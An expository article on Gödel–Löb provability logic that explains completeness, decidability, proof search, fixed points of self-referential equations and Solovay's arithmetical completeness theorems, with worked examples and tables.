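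Whether a letterless formula, one without variables, is true at a world depends only on the world's height. By transitivity, a world of height h sees worlds of every smaller height and no others. So for letterless B, □B is true at a world of height h exactly when B is true at all heights below h. If boxes are nested at most d deep in a letterless formula, the formula has the same truth value at all heights from d upward.

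### Segerberg's completeness theorem

The correspondence theorem does not guarantee that GL proves every formula valid on its frames. The axiom □(□A ↔ A) → □A is a modal version of Löb's answer to Henkin, that a sentence provably equivalent to its own provability is provable. This axiom is valid on exactly the same frames as Löb's axiom, but adding it to K gives a logic that does not prove □A → □□A, which is valid on all of those frames.

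In 1971, Krister Segerberg proved that GL is complete for finite transitive irreflexive trees, meaning that every formula valid on all such trees is a theorem of GL. A tree here has a root that sees every other world, and the worlds that see any given world form a chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Segerberg was unaware of the logic's arithmetical significance, and Dick de Jongh and Kripke independently proved completeness for transitive, conversely well-founded frames.

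The standard way to prove completeness is to build one canonical model that refutes every non-theorem. A set of formulas is consistent if GL does not prove the negation of any finite conjunction of its members. The worlds of the canonical model are the maximal consistent sets, to which no other formula can be added without making them inconsistent. A set X sees Y if Y contains A whenever X contains □A. For K, T and S4, the corresponding model has a frame of the right kind, but for GL it does not.

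For GL, some worlds of the canonical model see themselves. To find one, take any n reflection principles □A → A and a chain of n + 1 worlds. Each principle fails at no more than one world on the chain, namely the last one at which A is false. So at least one world makes all n principles true, and any finite set of reflection principles is consistent. The set of all of them is then consistent too, and some maximal consistent set X contains it. Whenever □A is in X, A is in X as well, so X sees itself. (This does not conflict with the earlier proof that GL plus the reflection principle is inconsistent. That proof applied necessitation to a reflection principle, which is legitimate for an axiom but not for an assumption.)

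*The repair.* Suppose GL does not prove D. The repaired model uses only the subformulas of D, which are the formulas that make up D, including D itself, and their negations. A world is now a consistent set that contains, for each subformula, either the subformula or its negation. If D has n subformulas, there are at most 2ⁿ worlds. Let X see Y when both of these conditions hold:

- for every □B in X, both B and □B are in Y;
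- Y contains some □E that is not in X.

The second condition prevents a world from seeing itself, and together the two conditions make the relation transitive. Let a variable be true at X exactly when it belongs to X. The main step is to show that every subformula of D is also true at X exactly when it belongs to X. Only the boxed subformulas are nontrivial. If □B is in X, then B is in every world that X sees, by the first condition. If □B is not in X, there must be a world Y that X sees and that contains ¬B.

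To find Y, let □C₁, …, □Cₖ be the boxed formulas in X, and consider the set consisting of C₁, □C₁, …, Cₖ, □Cₖ, □B and ¬B. If this set were inconsistent, GL would prove:

1. (C₁ ∧ □C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₖ ∧ □Cₖ) → (□B → B).
2. (□C₁ ∧ … ∧ □Cₖ) → □(□B → B), from line 1 by necessitation, distribution and axiom 4.
3. (□C₁ ∧ … ∧ □Cₖ) → □B, from line 2 by Löb's axiom.

But X contains □C₁, …, □Cₖ and ¬□B, so line 3 would make X inconsistent. The set is therefore consistent, and we can extend it to a world Y by adding each missing subformula or its negation, one at a time. Y is accessible from X because □B is in Y but not in X. Since GL does not prove D, ¬D is consistent and belongs to some world, where D is false.

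Suppose D is false at a world r of a finite frame under some valuation. We can build a tree from the frame by taking as new worlds the chains of steps that begin at r. One chain sees another if the second continues the first, and each chain inherits the valuation of its last world. The tree is finite because the frame is finite and no chain repeats a world. Every formula has the same truth value at a chain as at its last world, so D is false at the root.

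Maggesi and Perini Brogi adapted this argument from a textbook by George Boolos and checked all of it by computer except the step to trees. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) adds that step in the proof checker Lean, because Solovay's theorem requires a model with a root.

### Decidability and complexity

A machine can now decide whether GL proves a given formula. If the formula has n subformulas, checking every model with at most 2ⁿ worlds is enough. This procedure always ends, but it is far too slow to use in practice. The formula □p ∨ □¬p has five subformulas, so the models can have up to 32 worlds, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different relations on 32 worlds.

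Searching through trees takes far less memory. In the repaired model, each step up a chain keeps all the boxed formulas already present and adds at least one more. A chain therefore has no more steps than D has boxed subformulas. A world needs only one successor for each boxed subformula that is false at it. The full tree can be exponentially large, but the search can examine one branch at a time and reuse the memory for the next.

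So the problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable using memory polynomial in the length of the input. It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. All known methods for PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time in the worst case. By comparison, deciding whether a formula is a propositional tautology is coNP-complete, and coNP is contained in PSPACE.

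The hardness comes from branching. Richard Ladner showed in the 1970s that K, T and S4 are PSPACE-complete by translating statements such as "for every p there is a q such that…" into modal formulas. The translated formula can be true only in a model that branches at each "for every", with one branch for each truth value of the variable. Pakhomov (2013) notes in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* that the result extends easily to GL, and that later work proved it even for formulas with a single variable. *Modelling of logical systems by means of their fragments* (2025) shows that one variable is enough for PSPACE-hardness in every logic between K and GL.

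It is easy to decide whether a letterless formula, one without variables, is a theorem of GL. A letterless formula with boxes nested d deep is a theorem exactly when it is true at heights 0 to d, and one can compute those d + 1 truth values in polynomial time. The problem is also easy in T and S4, where every letterless formula is equivalent to ⊥ or to ¬⊥. *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard* (2020) points out, however, that in K the problem is PSPACE-complete even for letterless formulas. *Logics with the axiom of convergence* (2025) gives the same result for K4, so adding Löb's axiom to K4 makes the problem easy for these formulas.

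### Searching for proofs

The axioms of GL are a poor guide for a search. To derive B by modus ponens, one must first guess a formula A such that GL proves both A and A → B, and A could be anything. Sequent calculi avoid this guessing. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ means that if every formula in Γ is true, then at least one formula in Δ is true. Giovanni Sambin and Silvio Valentini's calculus for GL has the usual rules for the connectives and one rule for the box:

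from □A, Γ, □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ ⇒ □A.

Here □Γ is the result of putting a box in front of each formula in Γ. Read from conclusion to premise, the rule is a search for a countermodel. If □A is false at a world, that world sees one at which A is false and □A is true, by the same choice of a last counterexample as in the correspondence proof. The extra □A on the left records this fact. The search for a proof of Löb's axiom takes three steps:

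1. The goal is □(□p → p) ⇒ □p.
2. The box rule reduces it to □p, □p → p, □(□p → p) ⇒ p.
3. The rule for → on the left splits this into two sequents. One has p on both sides and the other has □p on both sides, so both hold.

Valentini proved in 1983 that the calculus does not need the cut rule, which would allow a proof to pass through an arbitrary intermediate formula. Every formula in a cut-free proof is a subformula of the conclusion, so a search for a proof does not have to guess intermediate formulas. In 2014, Daniyar Shamkanov started from a calculus for K4, which lacks Löb's axiom, and allowed a branch of a proof to stop when it reaches a sequent that already occurs lower on the same branch. These circular proofs yield exactly the theorems of GL.

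Maggesi and Perini Brogi built their prover on Sara Negri's calculus, in which proofs refer explicitly to worlds through expressions such as x : A, "A is true at x", and xRy, "y is accessible from x". They had first given HOL Light's general-purpose search the definition of truth in finite models, but it could not even prove □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥. The new program proved 56 test formulas in about 3.5 seconds. If it fails to find a proof, it provides the information needed to build a countermodel. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes a later library that includes this feature. The program can use more than polynomial memory, and Maggesi and Perini Brogi called a version that runs in PSPACE the "ideal goal".

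*Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (Lyon and Taher, 2026) presents an algorithm that reaches this goal. It uses Francesca Poggiolesi's calculus, whose basic objects, tree-hypersequents, are trees of sequents with one sequent for each world. A proof is then a tree of trees, and a straightforward search can grow exponentially. Lyon and Taher's algorithm keeps only one branch of the proof and one branch of worlds in memory. When several boxed formulas are false at a world, it opens a new world for one of them. If that attempt fails, it discards the new world and tries the next formula. One success is enough, because a sequent needs only one true formula on its right.

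This algorithm does not need to check for loops, unlike many search procedures for transitive logics. When it opens a world to make □A false, it marks □A as true at the new world and at all later ones on the branch. If it had to make □A false again further up, it would reach a contradiction, and that part of the proof would be complete. So a branch of worlds has at most N steps, where N is the number of subformulas. The sequents and the branches of the proof each have size at most proportional to N², so the algorithm needs memory at most proportional to N⁴. It answers only "valid" or "not valid", since writing out a countermodel could take exponential space.

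*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026) reproves Solovay's theorem by translating failed proof searches, rather than relational models, directly into arithmetic.

### Infinite sets of formulas

Segerberg's theorem covers single formulas, and therefore finite sets of formulas, since one can join their members with "and". It does not extend to infinite sets. Consider the set Σ that contains

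◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

Every finite part of Σ is true at the root of a finite chain. If the part contains no variable beyond pₙ, let a root r see worlds w₀, …, wₙ, let each wᵢ see the later ones, and make pᵢ true only at wᵢ. Then ◇p₀ is true at r because r sees w₀, and each formula □(pᵢ → ◇pᵢ₊₁) in the part is true at r because wᵢ sees wᵢ₊₁.

The formulas in Σ cannot all be true at any world x of a transitive, conversely well-founded frame. If they were, x would see a world y₀ where p₀ is true, because ◇p₀ is in Σ. By the next formula in Σ, y₀ would see a world y₁ where p₁ is true. By transitivity x would also see y₁, so the formula after that would apply at y₁ and give a world y₂, and so on forever. The worlds y₀, y₁, y₂, … would form an infinite ascending chain, which the frame cannot contain.

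Every finite subset of Σ has a model, but Σ itself does not, which logicians call a failure of compactness. The variables are essential to the example. The variable-free set ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥, … also requires longer and longer chains, but it has a model in which a root sees separate chains of every finite length. Every formula in the set is true at the root, although no chain is infinite. Σ has no such model because each of its formulas requires another world on the same chain.

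Strong completeness requires every consistent set of formulas, even an infinite one, to be true at some world of a suitable frame. Σ is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction from Σ would use only finitely many of its members, and those are true together in a model. But no world makes all of Σ true, so GL is not strongly complete for its frames. Adding axioms would not help, because no sound system with finite proofs could refute Σ. The limitation comes from the frames. GL is strongly complete for a class of topological spaces, as Golshani, Stepanov and Zoghifard (2026) recall in *Strong Completeness of Provability Logic for Uncountable Languages*.

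## Fixed points: how GL solves self-referential sentences

Gödel's sentence, Henkin's sentence and the sentence B in Löb's proof are solutions of equations. PA proves p ↔ ¬□p when p is Gödel's sentence, p ↔ □p when it is Henkin's, and p ↔ (□p → A) when it is B. The diagonal lemma gives a solution to each equation, but the solution is a long formula about a code number, and it is hard to tell from the formula whether PA proves it. The fixed-point theorem gives an equivalent modal formula, usually short, that does not refer to itself.

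### The theorem

A formula A(p) is modalized in p when every occurrence of p lies inside a □. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) → q are modalized in p, but p → □p is not. If A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula B that does not contain p, has no variables that A(p) lacks, and satisfies

GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

B is a fixed point of A(p). It is unique up to equivalence, since if GL also proves C ↔ A(C), then GL proves B ↔ C.

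Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that fixed points exist. The proofs are usually dated to 1975, although *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) places de Jongh's unpublished proofs in 1974. Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, credit Claudio Bernardi with proving uniqueness. Smoryński (2012), in *speaking of provability logic*, recalls that de Jongh and Löb had also proved uniqueness, before anyone had proved existence in general.

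### Why p must be inside a box

The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, because B ↔ ¬B is a contradiction and GL is consistent. Every formula solves p ↔ p, so its solution is not unique. In both equations, the truth value of the right-hand side at a world depends on the truth value of p at that same world. If A(p) is modalized in p, its truth value at a world depends on p only at the worlds accessible from that world.

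The condition also matches the scope of the diagonal lemma, which applies to formulas about the code of a sentence, such as "x is not provable". The equation p ↔ ¬p would require the formula "x is not true", which PA cannot express.

Modalized formulas always have fixed points, but so do some others. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) cites a theorem of Albert Visser that a fixed point exists whenever every occurrence of p outside the boxes is positive (roughly, under an even number of negations). The fixed point may not be unique, since the formula p itself meets this condition.

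### Uniqueness

Suppose that p ↔ A(p) and q ↔ A(q) are true at every world of a finite transitive irreflexive frame. We show by induction on height that p and q have the same truth value at every world x.

- *Height 0.* Since x sees nothing, every formula that begins with □ is true there. A(p) and A(q) differ only inside boxes, so they have the same truth value at x, and therefore so do p and q.
- *Greater heights.* Every world that x sees has a smaller height, so p and q agree at all of them. The boxed parts of A(p) and A(q) then agree at x, so A(p) and A(q) agree there, and therefore so do p and q.

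Now let B and C be two fixed points of A(p). In any such frame, give p the truth values of B and q those of C. GL proves B ↔ A(B) and C ↔ A(C), so both equivalences are true at every world, and B and C agree at every world. By Segerberg's completeness theorem, GL proves B ↔ C.

The induction at x uses the two equivalences only at x and at the worlds accessible from x. So GL proves that if p ↔ A(p) and q ↔ A(q) are both true and provable, then p ↔ q. Barasz and colleagues use this to show that if PA proves that two arithmetical sentences solve the same modalized equation, then PA proves them equivalent, however they were constructed. PA therefore proves that the sentence from the diagonal lemma is equivalent to the arithmetical translation of the modal solution.

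### From uniqueness to existence

On any one frame, we can easily find a solution by working up from height 0. At height 0 the truth value of A(p) does not depend on p, so we give p that value. This fixes A(p) at height 1, and we repeat the step at each greater height. By the fixed point theorem, a single modal formula defines the resulting set of worlds on every frame.

In *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, van Benthem finds this last part striking and gives de Jongh's example of an operator for which it becomes harder. Let MOST A be true at a world when A is true at more than half of the worlds it sees, and let each natural number see all smaller ones. The only solution of p ↔ MOST ¬p is the set of odd numbers. For instance, p is false at 2 because 2 sees 0 and 1, and ¬p is true only at 0. No formula built from MOST and the connectives defines the odd numbers.

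In GL, uniqueness itself leads to a formula. By Craig's interpolation theorem, if GL proves E → F, then there is a formula C, containing only variables that E and F share, such that GL proves E → C and C → F. Take these two formulas:

- E: p is true, and p ↔ A(p) is true and provable.
- F: if q ↔ A(q) is true and provable, then q is true.

GL proves E → F by uniqueness. The interpolant C contains neither p nor q, since neither letter occurs in both E and F. Any solution p implies C because GL proves E → C, and C implies any solution because GL proves C → F. So C is the fixed point.

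Saitou and Noguchi checked the fixed-point theorem in Lean using interpolation. Their program can compute a fixed point from a derivation in the sequent calculus, but someone has to enter the derivation by hand.

Löb's theorem alone does not guarantee fixed points. Kumasaka and Kurahashi study ordered structures that have operations for provability and refutability but need not have negation or implication. One of these structures satisfies an abstract form of Löb's theorem, but none of its elements is equivalent to its own refutability.

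### An algorithm

*Fixed point theorem of provability logic* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) describes a method that needs only the formula A(p). A(p) has the form C(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)), where the boxed formulas are the outermost ones that contain p. The symbol ⊤ stands for ¬⊥, which is always true.

1. If k = 0, then A(p) does not contain p and is its own fixed point.
2. Otherwise, for each i, replace □Dᵢ(p) with ⊤ in A(p). This leaves k − 1 boxed formulas that contain p. Find the fixed point Hᵢ of the new formula by the same method.
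3. The fixed point of A(p) is C(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

For ¬□p, replacing □p with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, so H₁ is ⊥ and the fixed point is ¬□⊥. The calculations for the other standard cases are just as short.

| Equation | H₁ | Fixed point | Meaning in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | □⊤, or simply ⊤ | a trivial truth |
| p ↔ □¬p | ⊤ | □¬⊤, or □⊥ | PA is inconsistent |
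| p ↔ (□p → q) | q | □q → q | if PA proves q, then q |

The first row shows that Gödel's sentence is equivalent in PA to the consistency of PA. The earlier proof of the second incompleteness theorem needed only one direction of this equivalence. Substituting the solution into its equation gives ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, and the left-to-right direction is the second incompleteness theorem, stated inside PA.

Henkin's sentence is equivalent to ⊤, so PA proves it, as Löb showed. A sentence equivalent to its own refutability is false because PA is consistent. But PA does not refute it, since a refutation would also prove PA's consistency. The last row agrees with the earlier result that the sentence in Löb's proof is equivalent to a reflection principle.

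The algorithm also works when the box contains other variables. Sevilla Molina solves p ↔ ¬□(q → p). H₁ is again ⊥, and the solution is ¬□¬q, or ◇q. Since □(q → p) means that PA + q proves p, p is a Gödel sentence for PA + q, and it is equivalent to the consistency of PA + q.

With two boxed formulas, the method is applied recursively. For example, p ↔ (□p → □¬p) describes a sentence equivalent to "if PA proves this sentence, PA also refutes it". Replacing □p with ⊤ leaves □¬p, whose fixed point H₁ is □⊥. Replacing □¬p with ⊤ leaves a tautology, so H₂ is ⊤. Substituting H₁ for p in □p and H₂ for p in □¬p gives the fixed point □□⊥ → □¬⊤, which simplifies to □□⊥ → □⊥. This means that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent.

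Van Benthem's proof that this method works is adapted from one by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson. On a finite transitive irreflexive frame, let p have the truth values that solve the equation. It is enough to show that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Dᵢ(p) agree at every world x. Since p is equivalent to C(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)), it is then also equivalent to C(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

Suppose first that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at x. By transitivity, it is also true at every world accessible from x. Replacing it with ⊤ therefore makes no difference at these worlds, so Hᵢ solves the original equation there. By uniqueness, Hᵢ and p agree at these worlds, so □Dᵢ(p) is true at x.

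Now suppose that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at x. Among x and the worlds it sees, let y be one of least height at which □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false. Then □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at every world that y sees, so by the first case Hᵢ and p agree at those worlds. Hence □Dᵢ(p) is false at y, which means that Dᵢ(p) is false at some world that y sees. Since x also sees that world, □Dᵢ(p) is false at x.

### Letterless formulas and the theories PA+n

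If p is the only variable in A(p), the fixed point is letterless, and we can also find it by computing the truth value of p at each height on a single chain of worlds. In the earlier example, p ↔ (□p → □¬p), both boxed formulas are true at height 0, so p is true. At height 1, □p is true and □¬p is false, so p is false. At greater heights, □p is false because p is false at height 1, which makes the implication, and therefore p, true. The formula □□⊥ → □⊥ is also false at height 1 and true at all other heights, so the two methods agree.

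A single chain is enough because the truth value of a letterless formula depends only on height, and is the same at every height from the formula's nesting depth up. Conversely, □ᵏ⊥ ∧ ¬□ᵐ⊥ is true at exactly the heights from m to k − 1, so the formulas □ⁿ⊥ can describe any such pattern. Čačić and Vuković (2012) give the resulting normal form as a disjunction of such conjunctions, which is unique unless GL proves the formula. They note that, as Boolos proved, formulas with variables have no comparable normal form.

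The heights at which a letterless formula B is true also show how much consistency one must assume to prove it. PA+n proves B exactly when B is true at every height from n up.

| Formula | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and up | First PA+n that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | true | true | true | PA |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | PA+2 |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | none |

This criterion holds because PA+n has the same theorems as PA with the single added axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, which is true at exactly the heights n and above. If B is true at all those heights, GL proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → B. PA proves this implication too, so PA+n proves B.

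Conversely, suppose that PA+n proves B but B is false at some height h ≥ n.

1. GL proves B → (□ʰ⁺¹⊥ → □ʰ⊥), because the implication in brackets is false only at height h.
2. PA therefore proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → (□ʰ⁺¹⊥ → □ʰ⊥).
3. PA also proves □ⁿ⊥ → □ʰ⊥, because h ≥ n.
4. PA therefore proves □ʰ⁺¹⊥ → □ʰ⊥, whether or not □ⁿ⊥ holds.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □ʰ⊥. This is false, and PA is sound, so the supposition was wrong.

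By this criterion, if the boxes in B are nested d deep, PA+d proves either B or ¬B. All the axioms of PA+d are true, so the value at height d is also B's truth value in arithmetic. This gives a mechanical way to decide every arithmetical sentence built from ⊥, the connectives and "PA proves that". Harvey Friedman posed the problem of characterising the true sentences of this kind, and George Boolos, among others, solved it in the 1970s. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, note that for each pair of programs they define, some PA+n determines how the two act towards each other.

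### Several equations at once

Two sentences can also refer to each other. Consider the pair

p ↔ □q, q ↔ □p.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p ↔ □□p. The algorithm replaces the whole boxed formula □□p with ⊤, so H₁ is ⊤ and the solution is □□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. Then q is equivalent to □⊤, and so to ⊤. So if each of two sentences is equivalent in PA to the provability of the other, PA proves both. Equations of this kind arise in matches between programs that look for proofs about each other's actions.

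If the second equation is instead q ↔ ¬□p, then p ↔ □¬□p. The solution for p is □¬□⊤, which simplifies to □⊥, so q is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. Thus p is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA, and q to the consistency of PA+1.

The method extends to any number of equations in which every unknown occurs only inside boxes. We solve the first equation for its unknown, treating the others as ordinary variables, and substitute the solution into the remaining equations. The algorithm changes formulas only inside boxes, so the remaining unknowns stay inside boxes and we can solve the next equation in the same way. After solving the last equation, we substitute backwards to find the other unknowns. According to *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026), this reduction to single equations is an instance of Bekić's theorem. The solutions are again unique, and according to *A primer on provability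 logic*, so are solutions in the language of arithmetic.

### How far self-reference is dispensable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the theorem to show essentially that "self-reference is not really necessary". This is true of any sentence that solves a modalized equation, since an explicit formula can replace it. But the earlier proof that PA satisfies Löb's axiom did use a self-referential sentence, obtained from the diagonal lemma.

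The theorem also covers only self-reference that can be expressed with □ and the connectives. Rosser's sentence compares the codes of proofs, which GL's language cannot express. Smoryński reports that David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showed that uniqueness can fail for such sentences.

Unlike Gödel's sentence, a sentence about the size of its own proofs can be provable. Let N be a very large number that PA can define, and let S be a sentence equivalent in PA to "no proof of S has a code below N". If S had a proof with a code below N, PA could check that proof and refute S, so PA would be inconsistent. So S is true, and PA can prove it by checking the finitely many codes below N, but every proof of S has a code of at least N. Saitou and Noguchi verified a theorem of this kind in Lean, and remark that N can be so large that no human could write out a proof.

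## What GL says about arithmetic: Solovay's theorem and its limits

PA satisfies GL's axioms and rules, so every theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when □ stands for provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL leaves out no general principle that PA can prove about its own provability.

### Realizations

A realization f assigns an arithmetical sentence f(p) to each variable p. It extends to all modal formulas by these rules:

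- f(⊥) is 0 = 1.
- f(A → B) is f(A) → f(B).
- f(□A) is Prov(⌜f(A)⌝).

For example, if f(p) is Goodstein's theorem, then f(□p → p) is the sentence "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0". A letterless formula has the same realization under every f.

By Solovay's first theorem, GL proves A exactly when PA proves f(A) for every realization f. Solovay proved the new direction by constructing, for any formula A that GL does not prove, a realization f such that PA does not prove f(A). For example, a model with three worlds shows that GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is a realization f such that PA does not prove □f(p) ∨ □¬f(p). PA would prove this disjunction if it proved or refuted f(p), so f(p) is undecidable in PA.

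*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states a uniform version of Solovay's theorem, in which a single realization works for every non-theorem of GL.

### Turning a tree into arithmetic

Suppose GL does not prove A. By Segerberg's theorem, A is false at the root of some finite transitive irreflexive tree. Number its worlds 1 to n, with 1 as the root, and add a new root 0 from which all of them are accessible. Solovay defined a function h from the natural numbers to these worlds. Let λᵢ be the sentence "h eventually stops at world i".

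- h(0) = 0.
- If h(m) = i, and m codes a proof in PA of ¬λⱼ for some world j that i sees, then h(m + 1) = j.
- Otherwise h(m + 1) = h(m).

So h moves to a world only when it reaches a proof that it will not stop there. The definition is circular, since h depends on the sentences λⱼ, which describe h, but the diagonal lemma allows this. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* avoids the circular function and obtains the sentences λᵢ directly, by diagonalizing several equations at once. These equations compare the codes of proofs, so GL's fixed-point theorem does not cover them.

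PA proves four facts about h:

1. Exactly one of λ₀, …, λₙ is true. Every move goes up a finite tree, so h must stop.
2. If i sees j, then λᵢ → ◇λⱼ. Every theorem has proofs with arbitrarily large codes. If PA proved ¬λⱼ, h would meet such a proof after reaching i and would move on.
3. If i is not 0, then λᵢ → □¬λᵢ. Only a proof of ¬λᵢ could have brought h to i.
4. λᵢ → □(h stops at i or at a world that i sees). If h reaches i, a finite calculation confirms it, so PA can prove it, and from i the function can only go up.

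For i other than 0, facts 3 and 4 together give λᵢ → □(h stops at a world that i sees).

Let f(p) be the disjunction of the sentences λᵢ for the worlds i at which p is true. For every formula B and every world i except 0, if B is true at i then PA proves λᵢ → f(B), and if B is false at i then PA proves λᵢ → ¬f(B). The proof is by induction on the length of B, and only formulas that begin with □ need an argument.

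If □B is true at i, then B is true at every world j accessible from i, so PA proves λⱼ → f(B) for each such j. Since λᵢ implies that PA proves the disjunction of these λⱼ, λᵢ also implies □f(B).

*□B is false at i.* Then B is false at some j accessible from i, so PA proves f(B) → ¬λⱼ. Therefore □f(B) implies □¬λⱼ, which is incompatible with λᵢ by fact 2.

### Why the function never moves

Suppose h stops at some world i other than 0. Then λᵢ is true, but by fact 3 PA proves ¬λᵢ. Since PA is sound, λᵢ is false, a contradiction. So h stays at 0 forever. *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) notes that PA cannot prove that h is constant. This is because λ₀ is true, so by fact 2 every other sentence λⱼ is consistent with PA, and each contradicts λ₀.

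Solovay's theorem now follows. Since A is false at world 1, PA proves λ₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬λ₁. But λ₁ is consistent with PA, so PA does not prove f(A).

The new root is necessary because fact 3 fails at the world where h actually stops. If h started at world 1, λ₁ would be true and PA could not prove ¬λ₁, so the argument for □B would fail at world 1, where A is false.

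In the countermodel to □p ∨ □¬p, worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, and p is true only at world 2. The sentence f(p) is λ₂, "h stops at world 2", which is false, but PA cannot refute it.

The construction relies on PA's ability to describe a tree and a search through proofs. *Provability Models* (Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda, 2025) studies the reading of □A as "a fixed propositional theory proves A". Under this reading, GL is sound for every theory that contains GL but complete for none, mainly because a propositional theory cannot simulate a relational model as PA can. The paper's provability models supply the missing structure by attaching a separate theory to each world. □A is true at a world when the theory at every world accessible from it proves A.

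For four decades, proofs of Solovay's theorem kept his central idea of building the required sentences as fixed points. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gives a proof that uses no fixed points, the first such proof its author knew of. In April 2025, Saitou and Noguchi completed a computer-checked proof of the theorem in Lean.

### What is true and what PA can prove

The reflection principle □p → p is true under every realization because PA is sound, but GL does not prove it. The axioms of the logic GLS are all theorems of GL and all formulas of the form □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Solovay's second theorem is that GLS proves A exactly when f(A) is true for every realization f.

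GLS must do without necessitation, which clashes with reflection. It proves □⊥ → ⊥ but not □(□⊥ → ⊥).

| Formula | Always true (GLS)? | Always provable in PA (GL)? |
|---|---|---|
| □p → □□p | yes | yes |
| □p → p | yes | no |
| □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p) | yes | no |
| □(□p → p) | no | no |
| p → □p | no | no |

Each logic's theorems determine the other's. GL proves A exactly when GLS proves □A, because f(□A) is true exactly when PA proves f(A). In the other direction, GLS proves A exactly when GL proves that the reflection principles □B → B, for the boxed subformulas □B of A, together imply A. There are only finitely many of these principles and GL is decidable, so GLS is decidable too.

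This reduction also leads to a proof of the second theorem. Suppose GL does not prove that A follows from these reflection principles. Then some finite tree has a root, world 1, at which they are all true and A is false. Define h as before, but also include λ₀ in f(p) whenever p is true at world 1. For subformulas of A, world 0 now behaves like world 1:

- If □B is true at 1, then B is true at every world above 1 and, by reflection, at 1 itself. So f(B) follows from every λᵢ, including λ₀, and PA proves f(B) outright. Hence PA proves □f(B).
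- If □B is false at 1, then B is false at some world j above it, and fact 2 gives λ₀ → ¬□f(B).

PA therefore proves λ₀ → ¬f(A). Since λ₀ is true, f(A) is false.

The two logics coincide if □A means "A is provable and true". Reflection is then trivial, since "A is provable and true" implies A, and PA can prove this without assuming that its own proofs are sound. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos showed that the logic of this reading is Grz, which adds □(□(A → □A) → A) → A to S4. Saitou and Noguchi verified that, under this reading, PA proves every realization of a formula exactly when every realization is true.

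### Which theories have GL as their logic

Let □ now stand for provability in some other theory T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Jongh and others showed in 1991 that Solovay's first theorem holds for T under two conditions:

- T extends IΔ₀+EXP, which allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers and adds the axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x.
- T proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that A(x)", where A(x) has only bounded quantifiers and is therefore mechanically checkable.

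Albert Visser weakened the second condition by showing that GL is the logic of T unless T proves □ⁿ⊥ for some n. If it does, its logic is GL plus the axiom □ⁿ⊥ for the smallest such n. For example, PA + □⊥ proves its own inconsistency, so its logic contains □⊥ and therefore □A for every A.

So GL reveals little about any particular theory. PA and the set theory ZF share it, although Saitou and Noguchi note that the Magari algebras of the two theories are not isomorphic. The always-true principles depend more on the theory. Let A be the false statement that some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0, and let T be PA with A as an added axiom. T meets both conditions above, so its provability logic is still GL. But T proves A, so □A → A is false. The always-true principles for T form a logic weaker than GLS, called D and due to Giorgi Japaridze. D adds to GL only ¬□⊥ and reflection for disjunctions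 of boxed formulas.

*Weak arithmetic.* The theory IΔ₀+Ω₁ replaces EXP with the weaker axiom that x^log(x) exists for every x. GL is sound for this theory, but whether it is complete is a long-standing problem. Joosten and Visser (2000), in *The Interpretability Logic Of All Reasonable Arithmetical Theories*, named this as one of the field's three great problems, together with the same question for Samuel Buss's related theory S¹₂. The difficulty is fact 4, which requires T to prove that T can prove whatever a finite calculation confirms. The usual proof of this principle needs EXP. In 1993, Alessandro Berarducci and Rineke Verbrugge found suitable realizations for a restricted class of formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia still listed the problem as open in 2017 and suggested that the answer may depend on open questions in computational complexity. In September 2026, Saitou and Noguchi described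 the underlying principle as still unresolved for S¹₂.

*Constructive arithmetic.* Heyting arithmetic (HA) has PA's axioms but not the law of excluded middle, and its provability logic differs from GL. For example, HA satisfies Daniel Leivant's principle □(A ∨ B) → □(A ∨ □B), but PA does not. When B is ¬A, the left side is always true, but GL does not prove the right side, □(A ∨ □¬A). *On the Provability Logic of HA* (2022) settled another of the three great problems by proving that the system iGLH is complete for HA.

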